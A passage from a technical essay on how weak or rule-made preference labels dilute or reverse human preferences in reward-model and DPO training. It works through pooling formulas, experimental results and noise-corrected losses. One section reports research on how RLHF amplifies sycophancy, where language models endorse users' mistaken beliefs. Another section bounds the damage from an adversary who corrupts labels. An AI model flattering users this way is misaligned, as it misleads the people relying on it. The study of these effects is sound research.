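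Now pool $n$ human and $N$ weak labels with equal weight. The expected total is $(n + sN)m$, and chance variation around it is about $\sqrt{n+N}$. The ratio between these two numbers determines how reliably the total points the right way. Human labels alone would reach the same ratio if their number were

$$\frac{(n+sN)^2}{n+N}$$

Together, 1,000 human labels and 10,000 weak labels with 60% accuracy are only as informative as about 818 human labels. That is less than the 1,000 human labels provide alone, because the weak labels add more variation than signal.

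Giving each weak label a weight of $s$ avoids this loss. It is the best possible weight in this model, and it raises the worth of the whole set to

$$n + s^2N$$

This is 1,400 in the example. For a calibrated discriminator, the ideal weight is the one Afzali and colleagues gave their pseudo-labels. The table compares the two ways of using weak labels as the number of labels grows.

| Weak labels added to 1,000 human ones | Worth with equal weights | Worth with ideal weights |
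|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 640 | 1,120 |
| 10,000 | 818 | 1,400 |
| 15,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 50,000 | 2,373 | 3,000 |

Equal weighting does the most harm at 3,000 weak labels and breaks even at 15,000. To find the break-even point for other accuracies, require the pooled worth to exceed $n$. Multiplying out $(n+sN)^2 > n(n+N)$ and dividing by $N$ leaves $s^2N > n(1-2s)$, so pooling helps when

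$$N > \frac{n(1-2s)}{s^2}$$

At an accuracy of 75% or more, the right side is zero or negative, so any number of weak labels helps. Below that, for every 1,000 human labels, a developer needs more than 1,250 weak labels at 70% accuracy, 15,000 at 60% and 80,000 at 55%. A small batch of poor labels can therefore do harm even when a much larger batch of the same quality would help, but only if the errors are random.

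The formulas describe near-ties. When people split 80–20, an ideally weighted weak label with 60% accuracy is worth 0.026 human labels, compared with 0.04 near a tie. Pooling 10,000 such labels with 1,000 human ones also lowers the observed preference from 80% to 58%. The calculation assumes that weak labels cover the same kinds of texts as the human ones. They can be worth more if they cover prompts that people never judged.

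Other methods give similar estimates of how many noisy labels match one correct label. *Who Said What* (2017) used mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the right answer, to make this estimate for images of handwritten digits. If labels for the ten digits are right 20% of the time, 60,000 of them should be worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to those from the 60,000 noisy ones.

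*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) applies the same measure to medical images, and near 50% accuracy it also grows in proportion to $s^2$. By this measure, when two classes are equally common, 10,000 labels of 60% accuracy are worth about 290 perfect ones. The figure is lower than 400 because the measure compares weak labels with error-free labels, not with votes from a divided public. The paper's formula for random errors implies that extra weak labels never hurt. This is true with ideal weights, but the formula does not account for the loss that equal weighting can cause.

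Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model trained with DPO or a similar loss can rank nearly all new pairs correctly even when the noise rate $e$ is fairly close to 50%, if it has enough labels. When the data are hard to separate, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with noise-free labels, that means at least 6.25 times as many at a 30% noise rate and 25 times as many at 40%, which is consistent with each noisy label being worth $s^2 = (1-2e)^2$ of a clean one.

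The proof requires label flips unrelated to the texts and a limited number of training steps. It also assumes that the model's representations of the two kinds of example form tight clusters that lie far apart. Im and Li tested this last condition by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about two behaviours. The model stayed accurate up to a higher noise rate on the behaviour whose two kinds of example had representations further apart. A subtle preference, such as one for a slightly warmer tone, may not separate the texts so clearly.

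Random label errors do substantial harm in a dataset of ordinary size. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. A reward model then compared its outputs with those of a version trained on the original labels. The model trained on reversed labels won 45.9% of contests with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. By the $s^2$ rule, 19,852 labels with 30% noise are equivalent to about 3,200 without it. The drop in win rate also reflects smaller score gaps at an unchanged $\beta$.

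### One-sided errors can reverse a preference

Now suppose that 1,000 human labels favour vivid prose over plain prose 80% of the time, while a rule favours vivid prose only 40% of the time. The developer adds 9,000 labels from the rule. The pooled preference for vivid prose is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 0.4 \times 9{,}000}{10{,}000} = 44\%$$

The discriminator now scores plain prose higher by 0.24. A generator that began with an even mix writes vivid prose 44% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 8% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ partly restores a preference that random flips have weakened, but here it strengthens the wrong preference.

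The rule need not be especially inaccurate. If it reverses half of the votes for vivid prose and none of the votes for plain prose, it agrees with people on 60% of pairs. If the same share of errors fell at random across all pairs, the weak labels would favour vivid prose on 56% of pairs. The table compares the pooled preference for vivid prose in the two cases.

| Weak labels added to 1,000 human ones | Random errors | One-sided errors |
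|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 62% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 58% | 44% |
| 90,000 | 56% | 40% |

With one-sided errors, the preference disappears at 3,000 weak labels and reverses beyond that. Adding more labels from the rule brings the result closer to the rule's 40%. To keep vivid prose ahead with 9,000 weak labels, the developer would have to give each one less than a third of the weight of a human label.

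Errors in one direction can also exaggerate a preference that people hold. If the rule favoured vivid prose 95% of the time, the pooled preference would be 93.5%, and the generator would write more vividly than people want. Systematic errors do little harm, however, if they seldom change which text counts as better. This is presumably why a systematic shift in the graded preference labels hardly changed the discriminator's accuracy in an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). Random labels did more harm. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them.

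Such changes can occur even when average accuracy is high. If people choose the longer text in 80% of pairs, the rule "prefer the longer text" is 80% accurate, above the 75% line, but it is wrong on every pair where people chose the shorter text. If all those pairs share a feature, such as a prompt that asks for a brief answer, the rule's labels train the model to prefer the opposite of what people want for that whole group.

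Xu and colleagues found groups like this in chest X-rays labelled by a vision-language model. They measured how often a randomly chosen image in a category scored higher for that category than a randomly chosen image outside it. Guessing would give 50%, but the result for the category "no finding" was 28%. Labels that are wrong this consistently push a model towards the opposite of the truth.

Xu and colleagues describe the total error of a model trained on $n$ expert and many weak labels as

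$$\frac{a}{(n+\lambda N)^b} + \frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n)^\rho} + \text{a constant}$$

Both kinds of label reduce the first term, which comes from having too little data, but only expert labels reduce the second, which comes from the weak labeller's systematic errors. The formula therefore predicts that weak labels help when expert labels are scarce and do harm once a model trained on expert labels alone would outperform the weak labeller. In the experiments, weak labels began to do harm at about 100 expert labels for tissue samples, 20 to 50 for skin lesions, and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

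They also replaced the weak labels with labels that had random errors at the same rate. The weak labels' systematic errors did more harm than the random ones on tissue samples and skin lesions, but less on chest X-rays. On the X-rays, the weak labels mostly separated normal images from abnormal ones, which still helped with recognising particular diseases, whereas random errors destroyed that information. So systematic errors are not always worse, at least for medical images with many related categories.

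Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a similar contrast for preferences. They consider an adversary who reads the dataset and changes a share $\alpha$ of the labels, after which a further share $e$ of all labels flips at random. Leaving out constants, the resulting generator falls short of the best one by at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{1-2e}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

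where $n$ is now the total number of labels. At a 30% noise rate, random flips multiply the second term by 2.5, but the term still shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. The adversary's share does not shrink. If the adversary acts after the random flips, $\alpha$ also grows by a factor of 2.5, because the correction for random flips gives every label more influence, including the ones the adversary changed.

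The result assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons cover all those features and that the developer knows the random noise rate. Its limit is also for the worst case, in which the wrong labels are chosen to do as much damage as possible. A length rule's errors are not chosen that way, so they would usually do less damage than the limit allows.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues represented a preference as a list of weights on features and measured the angle between the true and learned weights. With accurate labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Averaged over noise rates of 10% to 40%, it rose to 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The simulations with feature-dependent flips also used a lopsided distribution of features, so the kind of error may not explain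 the whole difference. A loss corrected for random flips brought the strength of the learned preference closer to the truth but left both angles almost unchanged.

Human labels can contain one-sided errors as well. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study language models' tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the discriminator scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is positive. Here $p$ is the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair.

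Random label errors can reverse the average preference between two kinds of answer, even when they leave the order within each pair unchanged. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes against each of nine correcting answers but only 1% against a tenth, excellent one. It wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the correcting answers score higher on average. If 30% of labels then flip at random, the average becomes +0.06, because the flips shrink the one strong preference far more than the nine mild ones.

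According to Shapira and colleagues, the sign of this average determines which way a lightly optimised generator shifts. Stronger optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few exceptional ones can reverse the shift. Their proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. In tests with real discriminators, answers that agreed with a mistaken belief in the prompt scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of such prompts. Best-of-n selection from more candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

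### Could a flexible discriminator learn both patterns?

A large discriminator can learn separate preferences for different kinds of text instead of averaging the human and weak labels. If people judged only fiction and the rule labelled only news reports, the discriminator could learn to favour vivid prose in fiction and plain prose in news. The 9,000 weak labels would then do little harm to the preference in fiction. The discriminator could also tell the two sets apart by style, for example if the human-labelled pairs came from an older generator with a recognisable style. But it would then score new texts according to whichever set they resemble, and texts from the current generator may look more like the weakly labelled ones.

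If both sources label the same kinds of pairs, the texts contain no information about which pattern applies, so the best prediction is 44% for a discriminator of any size. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the discriminator's input. The source of a label is hidden context whenever a developer merges two datasets without recording where each label came from.

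Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry discriminator trained on such a mixture ranks texts by their average chance of beating the other texts, if all pairs appear equally often in the training data. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that can rank another option above the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of the labels come from people, who all rank a vivid text above a plain one and the plain one above a dull one. The other 40% come from a labelling rule that ranks plain above dull and dull above vivid. The vivid text beats each of the others 60% of the time. The plain text beats the vivid one 40% of the time and the dull one every time, an average of 70%. The discriminator therefore gives the plain text the highest score, even though people supplied most of the labels and always preferred the vivid text.

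Random flips alone cannot cause this. They pull every text's average towards 50% by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

Careful analysis can sometimes detect that a dataset mixes two patterns. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a discriminator on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The discriminator predicted a range of possible scores for each text rather than a single number. The labels did not record which instruction the annotator had followed, but the discriminator's predictions were still more uncertain where the two goals conflicted.

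In special cases, the comparisons even determine both patterns. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) analyses data from two groups that each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that comparisons of every pair among at least five texts are almost always enough to recover both sets of scores. Four texts are too few because they form six pairs, which give six percentages, but there are seven unknowns. Each group has three unknown score gaps, and the share of labels from each group adds one more. Five texts give ten percentages for nine unknowns.

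Preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, so a discriminator would have to find the patterns in features that recur across prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that two-way choices from groups with different preferences can be impossible to separate without further structure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that a split vote may come from lasting differences between labellers, from ties that a forced choice hides, or from both.

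Nor can a developer reliably pick out the wrong labels one at a time. If 80% of people prefer B, a label for A could be an error or an honest answer from the other 20%. Luo and colleagues prove that, when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows the true gap in scores will misjudge it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|\text{gap}|)}$$

This is 20% for an 80–20 preference. Finding every flipped label among 10,000 pairs with one label each would require a gap of about $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2, in every pair, which means 99.99% of people would have to agree on each pair.

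Even a perfect separation of the labels into two patterns would not show which pattern is human. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves every percentage in the data unchanged, a problem that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* calls label-switching ambiguity. Size doesn't identify the human group either, since the rule supplied 90% of the labels in the vivid-prose example. Only outside information, such as a record of which labels came from people, can identify it.

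## Do experiments show that weak labels dilute human preferences?

Some experiments show that weak labels dilute human preferences. In the clearest case, a discriminator trained on 14,472 human labels became barely better than guessing after researchers added about 130,000 labels made by rules. Other experiments found gains, mostly when human labels were scarce. Few studies test for dilution directly, which requires training one discriminator on the human labels alone and another on the mixture, then checking both against new human comparisons.

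### Rules about length and wording

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) tested labels generated by rules on four datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and less harmful of two chatbot answers. In the MT-Bench judgements, most of the annotators were graduate students. The labels in UltraFeedback and UBP, a recalculated version of it, come from GPT-4's ratings, so these two datasets can only show whether weak labels dilute GPT-4's preferences.

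For the three larger datasets, the researchers kept the labels on 1% to 10% of the pairs, set aside another 10% for testing and deleted the remaining labels. They then found that preferred answers tended to be longer and harder to read, with more numbers, a more positive tone and a less varied vocabulary. They turned each of these features into a rule that votes for one answer or abstains. GPT-4 suggested telltale phrases for another rule, and three more rules for HH-RLHF counted offensive, harmful and vulgar words. Snorkel, a tool for combining unreliable rules, weighted the votes and calculated the probability that each answer was preferred.

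The combined rules matched the deleted labels on 53% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 57% in UltraFeedback and 64% in UBP. They matched 68% in MT-Bench, but this was measured only on the labels used to fit the combination.

Several of the rules overlap. A longer answer usually contains more numbers and repeats more words, so three rules can label it the better answer just because it is longer. Combining the rules added little accuracy. On UBP and MT-Bench, the length rule alone would have been about as accurate.

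The overlap probably also explains why the combination was so overconfident. On UBP, it gave at least 95% confidence to 27,470 of its 51,531 labels, but only 64% of all its labels were right. If 95% of the confident labels had been right and the rest had been no better than chance, the overall figure would have been 74%.

One HH-RLHF prompt asks for the year Nebraska joined the union. The human annotator preferred "1867", but the rules, which don't check facts, ranked the longer, useless reply "What year?" higher.

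### More weak labels, worse discriminators

Hauptvogel and colleagues trained a discriminator on the original labels they had kept, then trained others on those labels plus weak ones, adding the most confident weak labels first. The table gives F1 scores, which here are close to the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. Once the number of weak labels reached the figure in the fifth column, the score stayed below that of the original labels alone.

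| Dataset | Original labels | F1, original labels only | Best F1 with weak labels (number added) | Stayed below from | F1 with all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No improvement | 956, the fewest tried | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No improvement | 988, the fewest tried | 51.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 9,839 | 52.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 15,315 | 51.7 |
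| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 1,802 | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 21,242 | 58.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | Never | 58.8 |
| UBP | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 2,670 | 65.6 |
| UBP | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 3,769 | 65.3 |
| UBP | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 5,129 | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | Never | 76.0 |

These figures come from the appendix, which contradicts the main text in places. For MT-Bench, the main text gives 989 original labels and 16,522 weak ones. The appendix gives 898 original labels, which fits better because the 386 test pairs are supposed to be 30% of the data, leaving about 900 for training. The main text also reports that the largest UBP set does best at 1,117 weak labels (692 in the appendix) and that the smallest falls back to its starting score at 529 (5,129 in the appendix).

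A few hundred or a few thousand confident weak labels usually helped a little, except with the two largest sets of human labels. But each best score is the highest of up to 14 runs on the same test pairs, so some of the gain is luck. Hauptvogel and colleagues also chose their rules by analysing 10% of each large dataset, so the runs with 1% or 2% of the labels indirectly drew on more labels than that.

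The last column is the strongest evidence of dilution. With all the weak labels added, the number of original labels made almost no difference to the scores. The three UBP discriminators started with scores from 65.1 to 71.6 and ended between 64.5 and 65.6, close to the rules' 64% accuracy. On HH-RLHF, scores started between 53.1 and 59.5 and ended near 52, while the rules were 53% accurate. The discriminators had evidently learned the rules and lost most of what else they had learned from the original labels.

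### Does the pooling formula predict these results?

If the weak labels' errors are random and every label gets equal weight, $n$ human labels and $N$ weak labels are together about as useful as $(n+sN)^2/(n+N)$ human labels. Here $s = 2a - 1$, where $a$ is the weak labels' accuracy. The results above allow a rough test of this formula.

For the largest HH-RLHF set, the formula predicts that 14,472 human and 130,248 weak labels are equivalent to only about 3,400 human labels. The discriminator did get worse, and by more than the formula implies, since it scored 52.1, compared with 53.1 when trained on just 1,448 human labels. For the smallest UltraFeedback set, the formula predicts a slight gain, from 968 labels to the equivalent of 1,070, and the score rose by 0.7 points. On MT-Bench, it predicts that 898 human labels and the 16,622 most confident weak ones are equivalent to about 2,700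 human labels, and the actual gain was large.

The formula correctly predicts whether adding all the weak labels helps or harms in eight of the eleven cases. The three wrong predictions are all on UBP. With the largest set, the formula predicts that the mixture is equivalent to about 7,400 labels, up from 5,726, but the score fell by six points. With the smallest, it predicts an increase from 1,146 to 5,300, but the score fell slightly.

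Systematic errors would produce this kind of miss, and the rules are a likely source of such errors because they always favour long answers with many numbers.

The test is crude, though. The formula applies to near-ties, and the test counts agreement with a single recorded label as accuracy, which understates the value of weak labels on a dataset such as HH-RLHF, where two people often disagree. The most confident weak labels may also be more accurate than average. In addition, each score comes from one training run.

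The MT-Bench gain is the least certain result. With 386 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about two points. The score fell from 77.3 to 72.0 when the number of weak labels rose from 1,902 to 2,416, which suggests a lot of chance variation. All 13 runs with weak labels beat the run without them, but all 13 comparisons depend on that single baseline run.

If the gain is real, the new texts may have caused part of it. For MT-Bench, Hauptvogel and colleagues took prompts from other datasets, had two 7-billion-parameter models answer them and applied the rules to those answers, instead of relabelling existing pairs. The weak labels therefore covered prompts that the graduate students had never seen. Nobody labelled these pairs by hand, so the accuracy of the weak labels is unknown.

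### 7,429 ratings of folk tunes

An earlier experiment combined hand-made and automatic labels for music. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern Branwen describes trying to improve a small GPT-2 model that wrote mostly Irish folk tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he trained a discriminator on his own comparisons, and then a generator on the discriminator's scores, using code that Ziegler and colleagues had released. He repeated this about 23 times, rating new tunes after each round.

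Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune and spent more than 40 hours on 7,429 ratings. He judged somewhat fewer pairs than that, because he recorded a tie as two opposite ratings. The full training set held 25,508 ratings, about 71% of them automatic. A tune lost automatically if a program could not turn it into a sound file of reasonable length, or if it contained a fragment from a list of repetitive passages that earlier generators had produced.

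In a blind test, Branwen preferred the trained generator's tune in 93 of 210 pairs (44%, though his write-up gives 46%). With so few pairs, the result is consistent with no change, but it makes a large improvement very unlikely. He also sampled tunes from the two models with different settings, which may have favoured one of them.

He later suspected the automatic ratings. By the end, broken tunes made up most of the training data, so the discriminator may have learned mostly syntax and little about what makes a tune pleasant. If so, labels can dilute a preference even when they are correct. An unplayable tune is surely worse than a playable one, but knowing this does not help to choose between two playable tunes.

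The Bradley-Terry loss should limit this effect. A pair that the discriminator already ranks correctly with 99% confidence produces a gradient of 0.01 on the scores, compared with 0.5 for a pair it rates at 50%. Once the discriminator had learned to recognise broken tunes that confidently, 18,000 such pairs would have no more effect than about 360 pairs rated at 50%. But it may never have learned to do so. Training runs kept collapsing into tunes that repeated a note or a short phrase, and the discriminator kept rewarding them, even after Branwen had added many examples to the list of banned fragments.

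A programming error may have added some noise to the labels. Branwen meant to record a tie when both tunes were broken, but his published script declares the second tune the winner as soon as the first fails, so it never reaches the instruction for a tie. Because the script shuffles the tunes, the resulting labels are random and not biased towards any kind of tune.

Branwen offers several other explanations for the failure and favours the simplest, that 7,000 ratings were too few. Ziegler and colleagues had used up to 60,000 for summaries. Their pairs also shared an opening and differed only in the continuation, whereas Branwen compared unrelated tunes, so each of his ratings gave less information about why one was preferred. He also set the training parameters by intuition. He never tested his suspicion directly by training a discriminator without the automatic ratings. Each automatic rating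 is tagged and the data are public, so this test is still possible.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Researchers can control the noise rate exactly by corrupting a chosen share of labels they treat as correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for Reddit summaries and chatbot answers. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human annotator and corrupted its labels. They then trained a 770-million-parameter generator on those labels with DPO and measured how often the reward model scored the new generator's texts higher than the starting model's.

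Up to a noise rate of 30%, each 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but made the generator worse at 50% noise.

The rule that a noisy label is worth $s^2$ of a clean one helps explain why the damage accelerates as noise rises. A dataset with 10% noise is worth 64% as many clean labels, and one with 20% noise is worth 36%, a little over half as much. Going from 30% to 40% noise cuts the worth to a quarter, from 16% to 4%, and at 50% nothing is left. Quality tends to rise by a steady amount with each doubling of the labels, so each equal step in noise lowers quality by more than the last. At 45% noise, only 1% of the worth remains, but with four pairs for each of up to 93,000 posts, that could still amount to several thousand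 clean labels.

The noise rate fits this picture in the largest HH-RLHF mixture but not in the largest UBP mixture. In the HH-RLHF mixture, about 42% of labels disagreed with the original annotators, which is in the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler found steep losses. In the UBP mixture, 32% disagreed, and random errors at that rate would have been fairly harmless, especially with so many added labels.

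Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried noise concentrated on close pairs, and noise from adding random errors to the reward model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three kinds did similar harm. They concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. This conclusion does not extend to systematic errors, such as those of a length rule, because none of the noise they tested favoured a particular kind of text.

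Dropping low-confidence pairs helped against the two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against uniformly random flips, which are as common in clear-cut pairs as in close ones. The test favoured this method because the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the correct answers. Snorkel's confidence in the rules was much less reliable.

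### Why did 25% corruption cost so little?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* seems more reassuring. It describes a discriminator trained on about 8,700 human comparisons from HelpSteer2, which use a seven-level scale to record how much better one answer is than the other. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones barely changed accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark (from 65.4% to 65.5%), but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.4% on RewardBench.

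Replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels and turns another 4% into ties, because three of the seven levels favour the same answer as the original label, three favour the other answer, and one is a tie. By the $s^2$ rule, the resulting dataset is as useful as a clean one a little over half its size. Stiennon and colleagues found that halving the number of comparisons lowered accuracy by about one point, so we should expect a small loss.

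Even the fall of 3.9 points on RewardBench may be partly due to chance. In the same experiment, accuracy was 80.8% when three quarters of the labels were shifted by one level and 84.6% when all of them were. More corruption should not raise accuracy, so runs apparently differ by nearly four points for other reasons.

The two noise experiments also measure different things. *Beyond Binary Preferences* measures only whether a discriminator ranks pairs correctly. Gao, Alon and Metzler measure what a generator writes after training. That output also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which random errors shrink.

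Neither experiment quite reproduces augmentation. Corrupting a dataset replaces good labels with bad ones and keeps the total fixed, while augmentation keeps every human label and adds weak ones. If the errors were random, augmentation would be safer than corruption, but on UBP, larger batches of weak labels still did more harm than smaller ones.

### Human labels mixed with a language model's

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which replaces the rules with a capable language model. The researchers used comparisons by visitors to Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs, and it agreed with the visitor 68% of the time. They then trained one small discriminator on 45,000 human labels, another on 110,000 Gemini labels for different pairs, and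 a third on both sets together.

The human labels alone gave the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. The Gemini labels alone gave a poor result, even though there were more than twice as many of them. The mixture fell between the two or, at best, matched the human labels, so adding 110,000 labels did not improve the result.

The pooling formula predicts almost exactly this result. At 68% accuracy, the mixture is worth about 46,500 human labels, hardly more than the 45,000 it started with, and the Gemini labels alone are worth about 14,400. Random errors are therefore enough to explain why the mixture did not help, so the result is not evidence of a reversed preference. With ideal weights, the same mixture should be worth about 59,400. When Driss and colleagues had the training process learn a weight for every pair, using a separate set of trusted comparisons, the mixture performed best of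 the three.

Gemini's labels may also have made the discriminator overconfident, if they consistently matched the majority's answer and so didn't reflect how divided people were. Overconfidence would raise the loss even where the discriminator's ranking was right.

Driss and colleagues also added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate the results. These made the discriminator worse, especially when there were few genuine comparisons. A dataset of supposedly human labels can therefore be diluted before a developer adds anything to it.

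*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares ways to spend a fixed budget on preference data. Synthetic data reached high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human data but soon stopped improving. Splitting the money between the two did not combine their strengths. The early plateau is consistent with systematic errors in the synthetic data. The human sources also differed widely in quality, so the choice of annotators may matter as much as the choice between people and machines. All the models were small, and a stronger judge might raise the plateau.

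Experiments with image generators provide similar evidence. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares plain mixing of human and synthetic labels with a method that estimates and corrects the synthetic labels' bias. Even when half the labels were human, an automatic scoring model scored images from the corrected version higher in 64% of comparisons for one generator and 61% for another. Plain mixing evidently left some bias uncorrected, but this comparison does not show whether training on the human labels alone would have worked better.

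### When 500 labels are all there is

Weak labels look better when the alternative is a very small human dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) started with 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. They recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed each answer, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on this activity to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained a generator on those pairs with DPO.

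They compared the result with a generator trained directly on the 500 human labels, using another language model to judge the answers. The largest generator, with 14 billion parameters, won 47% of comparisons when trained on the probe's labels, lost 29% and tied the rest. Two smaller generators also did better with the probe's labels. A fourth was almost even, winning 38.0% and losing 37.6%, and the smallest did slightly worse.

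Galatolo and Beloucif then gave the direct method more human labels. For four of the five generators, it overtook training on the probe's 50,000 labels at between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. For Gemma 3, the fifth, it was already ahead at 1,000. The probe was right on 57% to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs, so by the $s^2$ rule its 50,000 labels are equivalent to between 1,000 and 2,900 human ones, close to the measured range. On this dataset, then, a probe helps someone with 500 human labels, but someone with 5,000 would do better to train on those directly.

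This comparison replaces the human labels with the probe's labels instead of mixing the two, so it measures how useful weak labels are on their own, not whether they dilute human ones. Another limitation is that the judge is a model, although a small check with four human annotators gave similar results. In that check, DPO on the probe's labels clearly beat DPO on random labels but did worse than DPO on 50,000 original labels.

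In this experiment, the weak labeller's accuracy also depended greatly on whose preferences it had to match. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the 14-billion-parameter model to judge pairs itself, it agreed with GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback 71% of the time, but with people's choices in HH-RLHF only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Noisy human labels account for some of the gap, since two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs.

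*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar contrast between two human datasets. On Reddit summaries, a generator trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 60.2% for one trained on human labels. On HH-RLHF, the win rates were 49.2% and 55.7% respectively. Hauptvogel and colleagues' rules were also least accurate on HH-RLHF. Many studies of augmentation treat GPT-4's ratings as the human labels, and can therefore make weak labels look safer than they would be with real people's choices.

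## Which training methods limit the damage?

Several training methods undo much of the damage from random label errors, in some tests even with 40% of the labels reversed. Systematic errors are harder to correct. Most of these methods treat labels that disagree with the rest of the data as likely errors, so they may discount the human labels when a labelling rule's errors outnumber them. Finishing the training on human labels can help against systematic errors, as can adding pairs built to counter a bias the developer already knows about.

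### Human labels last

A discriminator trained on a shuffled mixture learns the average of its labels. In the example of 1,000 human labels that favour vivid prose 80% of the time and 9,000 rule-made labels that favour it 40% of the time, that average was 44%. If the developer trains on the weak labels first and the human labels last, the discriminator starts the final stage favouring vivid prose near 40% of the time and moves towards 80%, because that stage uses only human labels.

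How far the discriminator's preference moves depends on the step size. In a model with a single gap to learn, each label moves the gap by the step size times the gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the preference for vivid prose passes 50% after about 120 human labels and reaches 76% after all 1,000. With a step size of 0.001, it reaches only 49% after one pass over the human labels. Larger steps or more passes bring it closer to 80%, but they also let the discriminator fit individual annotators' mistakes.

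The final stage, training on the human pairs, corrects only the errors that those pairs reveal. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, such as vividness and length. A comparison then changes a feature's weight only if the two texts differ in that feature. If the texts in each human pair are equally long, the final stage keeps whatever the model learned about length from the weak labels, right or wrong. This is useful when the weak labels cover cases that people never judged and are mostly correct there. Large networks don't separate features so neatly, so the final stage can also overwrite some of what the model usefully learned from the weak labels.

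Zhou and Xu's story discriminator and Askell and colleagues' preference model pretraining both used weakly labelled data first and more reliable labels last. The final human labels mattered a great deal for the stories, but in the test with made-up symbols, a few true labels could not undo the effect of pretraining on a badly scrambled ranking. Both experiments compared training with and without one kind of label, so they do not show how much the order itself contributed.

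### Subtracting the expected errors

If the errors are random and the developer knows their rate $e$, the loss itself can correct for them. Let $L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss when $w$ counts as the winner. We want a combination $aL(w,l) + bL(l,w)$ that equals the loss with the right label, on average over the random flips. If B is the true winner, the label names B with probability $1-e$ and A with probability $e$, so the average is

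$$[(1-e)a + eb]\,L(B,A) + [(1-e)b + ea]\,L(A,B)$$

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the noise-corrected loss of *Provably Robust DPO* (2024):

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

With a noise rate of 30%, this is $1.75\,L(w,l) - 0.75\,L(l,w)$. If a share $q$ of the labels favours B, the learned preference for B settles at

$$\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

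In the earlier example, where 80% of people preferred B but random flips left only 62% of labels favouring it, this comes to 80% again.

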